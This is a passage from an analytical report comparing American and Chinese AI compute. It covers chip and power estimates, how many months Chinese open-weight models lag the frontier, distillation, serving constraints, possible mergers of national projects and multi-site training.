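The total is about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. The first three lines add up to 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China, close to the official figure. A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on what Chinese models need for training and use, also came to about 2.8 million. The figure for rented chips is the least certain because cloud companies don't publicly name their customers.

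SemiAnalysis counts 56 GW of data centres in the United States and 24 GW in China, a much smaller American lead of 2.3 to 1. This count greatly understates the American lead in AI compute because it measures power instead of compute and includes data centres that run websites, banks and company records. If 15 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents are in the United States, American data centres hold more than three times as much AI compute per gigawatt as Chinese ones.

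### How far behind Chinese models are

In December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download, was about three months behind the best public closed models. Sebastian Raschka, an AI research engineer, calculated this by using a single version of an index of model ability to find when a closed model first reached each open model's score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot had 337 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 368. An earlier Claude model had reached Kimi's score 93 days before.

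Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the frontier when Moonshot published it. The lag has since grown by 29 days because no one has released a better open model, and it will keep growing daily until someone does. Amazon's new open model, Ergo, was 175 days behind at its release, even though Amazon has far more computing capacity than Moonshot. A developer's resources are therefore a poor guide to how good its open model will be.

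Other tests find larger gaps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months in cybersecurity in October 2026 and at about seven months in a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found a lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity, down from six to ten through most of 2025. These studies compare open models with closed ones, but the leading open models were Chinese. In a direct comparison of the two countries from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four.

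Some of the difference comes from the tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, deliberately or by accident, so private tests are probably a better guide to ordinary use. Scores also don't show how much computing a model used to achieve them. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *On Kimi K3* that Moonshot reported this earlier model's results at maximum effort, which takes more tokens and therefore more computing. He guessed that the model was really about six months behind.

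All of these studies compare models that the public or outside testers can use. American developers have stronger models that they have not released. If a company uses a model internally for two months before release, a rival three months behind the public version is five months behind the company's best internal model. Chinese developers may hold models back too, so the true lag could be shorter than the public one, but it is probably longer.

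### Why a large compute gap produces a small lag

A gap in compute translates into surprisingly few months when the leaders are improving fast. The compute for the largest training runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year. Suppose that better methods also triple what developers get from each unit of compute every year, a rate chosen only for illustration. The frontier then advances 12.6-fold a year, and a rival's lag is:

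*Lag in years = log(compute gap ÷ rival's efficiency advantage) ÷ log(12.6)*

A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute and the same methods would be 11 months behind. If it got three times as much from each chip, it would be just under six months behind, and with five times as much, a little over three months. To explain the observed lag, Chinese developers would therefore have to be several times as efficient as the leader, but less than ten times.

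Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines three ways in which a developer with little compute could gain that advantage.

Scarce compute gives Chinese developers a reason to take risks on methods that use less of it, and DeepSeek has invented several. But richer companies can test more ideas and pay more for researchers. Some methods also save more compute in larger runs, which favours whoever has the most chips. Epoch AI doubts that inventing better methods helps poorer developers more than richer ones.

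Developers copy each other's published ideas. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several others built their own within months, sometimes with several times less compute. A follower doesn't have to repeat the failed experiments, but it would still need perhaps three months to train a new model, even if it knew the recipe immediately. The leading developers also copy from open Chinese models.

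A developer can collect many answers from a stronger model and train its own model on them, a practice often called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. Epoch AI estimates, on patchy evidence, that distillation can cut the compute needed several-fold, which is about the advantage the calculation requires. It works less well for small models, and models can learn some abilities only by trial and error.

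Distillation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, said distillation alone could not explain Kimi K3's results, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Followers also save money on practice tasks for training models, according to Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research. Leading American companies pay huge sums for new tasks, and followers buy the same ones later at a steep discount.

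In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin argues that withholding chips does not preserve a lead, since by his estimate China's lag shrank from 12–14 months to 2–3 months while the United States tightened its controls. His figure for the current lag is at the low end of the estimates. The narrowing shows that compute is far from decisive, but most of these shortcuts depend on someone else having done the expensive work first, so they can keep China close behind without putting it ahead.

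### Training, experiments and serving

A power shortage would probably hurt a developer's best model last, because training that model takes only part of the developer's compute. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates for three models from 2025. The chip counts are based on a 90-day run at 40% of the H100's 16-bit speed, and the power figures are based on 1.5 kW per chip.

| Model | Calculations in training | H100s needed | Site power | Score on Epoch AI's index |
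|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 1,400 | 2 MW | 145 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 21,000 | 32 MW | 150 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 160,000 | 240 MW | 147 |

The American figures are speculative, but the differences are too large for estimation error to explain them all. Grok 4 used over 100 times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking and scored two points higher, while GPT-5 beat Grok 4 with far less compute. Kimi came out four months after Grok 4, so it benefited from newer methods. Neither country would have lacked the electricity for any one of these runs, though training runs have since grown. But a run needs its whole supply of electricity in one place, or in a few well-connected places, for months.

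Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025 the largest company-owned systems had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs required, leaving ample capacity for other work.

Most of the computing capacity that extra electricity makes possible goes to experiments, in which developers test new methods on smaller models before they risk a large run. Epoch AI finds that experiments use more compute than final training, even at Chinese companies such as MiniMax and Zhipu. Experiments can run wherever there is spare power, so they are easier to move than a large training run. The effects of a power shortage would appear slowly, because developers would discover fewer improvements and their later models would be worse as a result.

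A shortage first affects serving, which means running a finished model for its users. Moonshot temporarily stopped taking new subscribers soon after it announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand exceeded what its chips could handle, according to Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that the model is so large that one recommended set-up uses at least 64 AI chips. In a post quoted by The Decoder, Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind wrote that a small developer may be able to train a frontier model that it "can't afford to serve".

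Publishing the weights partly solves this problem, because other companies then run the model on their own chips and electricity. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, thinks a lack of serving capacity is one reason Chinese developers release their models openly. OpenAI competes with these developers, so he has an interest in that explanation, but Moonshot's pause on subscriptions supports it.

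China can run AI models for more users than its total in H100-equivalents suggests. Chinese companies legally bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because they calculate more slowly than H100s. But according to ChinaTalk, their fast memory arguably makes each one better than an H100 at running models for users.

Serving customers also affects the quality of later models. It brings in the revenue that pays for training, and Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed developers will pull ahead in some areas by training directly on users' feedback. A company that turns customers away for lack of power loses their revenue and their feedback.

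A developer short of power can protect its main training run by cutting experiments or limiting users. Even if it cut everything equally, losing a fifth of its compute would set it back about one month, based on the growth rates in the earlier calculation. Morgan Stanley expected roughly a fifth of planned American data centre power to be missing after workarounds. Doubling China's compute would advance its progress by a little over three months. Both estimates assume that research continues at the same pace, so a shortage that slowed experiments for years would cause a longer delay.

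### One large project or many small ones

A country's total compute helps train better frontier models only if a single developer can use a large part of it at once. *Why America Wins*, by AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, starts from the same shares of the world's advanced AI chips as Pilz and colleagues: 75% in the United States, 15% in China and 10% elsewhere. It projects that these shares will hold through 2027. But it estimates that Google, the company with the most compute, has only about 15% of the world total, OpenAI 5% to 10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%.

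The size of the American lead then depends on who merges. The first two lines use the group's figures, and the third follows from its national shares.

| Case | Largest American project | Largest Chinese project | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mergers | 15% (Google) | 1% (DeepSeek) | 15 to 1 |
| China merges most of its compute | 15% to 20% | 10% | 1.5 or 2 to 1 |
| Both countries merge everything | 75% | 15% | 5 to 1 |

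The first line understates China's position because it uses DeepSeek, and larger companies such as ByteDance probably have more chips. Still, a merger of Chinese AI companies could improve the country's best model more than years of building power plants would. The forecast was that China would begin such a merger in 2026, but in December its leading models still came from competing companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

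Merging would also be harder than it looks from the shares. By ChinaTalk's count, all the chips inside China make up about 9% of the world total, so a project using 10% would need all of them, plus more rented abroad. Many of the chips in China are old or run different software, and using them all would leave none to serve users.

### Training across distant sites

A developer does not necessarily need all its power in one place. Pilz and colleagues projected that, if past trends continued, the largest AI supercomputer in 2030 would need two million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 GW of power. They thought companies could probably find the chips and the money, but said no existing industrial site draws close to 9 GW. They therefore expected developers to increasingly train single models across several sites.

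In the simplest version, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data, and the sites regularly exchange updates to keep the copies identical. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, would produce about 2 terabytes of updates per exchange at two bytes per parameter. A link that carries 10 terabits a second could send that in 1.6 seconds, and 3,000 km of optical fibre would add only about 15 milliseconds. If the sites exchanged updates every half minute, the wait would be a small part of the run, although the links would be expensive and a fault at one site could hold up the others.

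Training a model across several sites matters more to the United States than to China. Nine 1 GW sites could do the work of one 9 GW site, and American companies have already built 1 GW sites. Developers could build wherever the grid has room instead of waiting for one very large connection, which would make China's speed at building large power lines and substations less of an advantage. China could use the same method to combine scattered clusters, but it would still be short of chips. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented foreign chips for large training runs because of the delay in sending data over long distances. Limited link capacity and Chinese rules on sending data abroad seem more likely obstacles than the delay.

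### How the gap could change

Epoch AI thinks the compute gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two to three years, because of export controls and China's slow growth in chip production. Tang Jie, who heads Zhipu, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. AI that does research could widen it further even if each country's share of compute stayed the same, because companies with more chips can run more AI researchers. Such AI would also make experiments, and the electricity for them, more valuable.

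Those researchers would still compete for chips. AI Futures Project models a company whose research staff AI expands a thousandfold, with every member as good as the best human researchers. In the model, progress speeds up only 25-fold because the company has too little compute to test all their ideas. The group uses this to argue that China's larger pool of engineers cannot make up for its shortage of chips.

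The group does not expect energy to be a big obstacle for the United States by 2027 or 2028, but it accepts that China would be in a strong position if the decisive advances came in the 2030s. It expects a slight American lead in 2027 to shrink to almost nothing by 2030 if chip controls are weakly enforced, and a strong lead to last until at least 2035 if they are strictly enforced.
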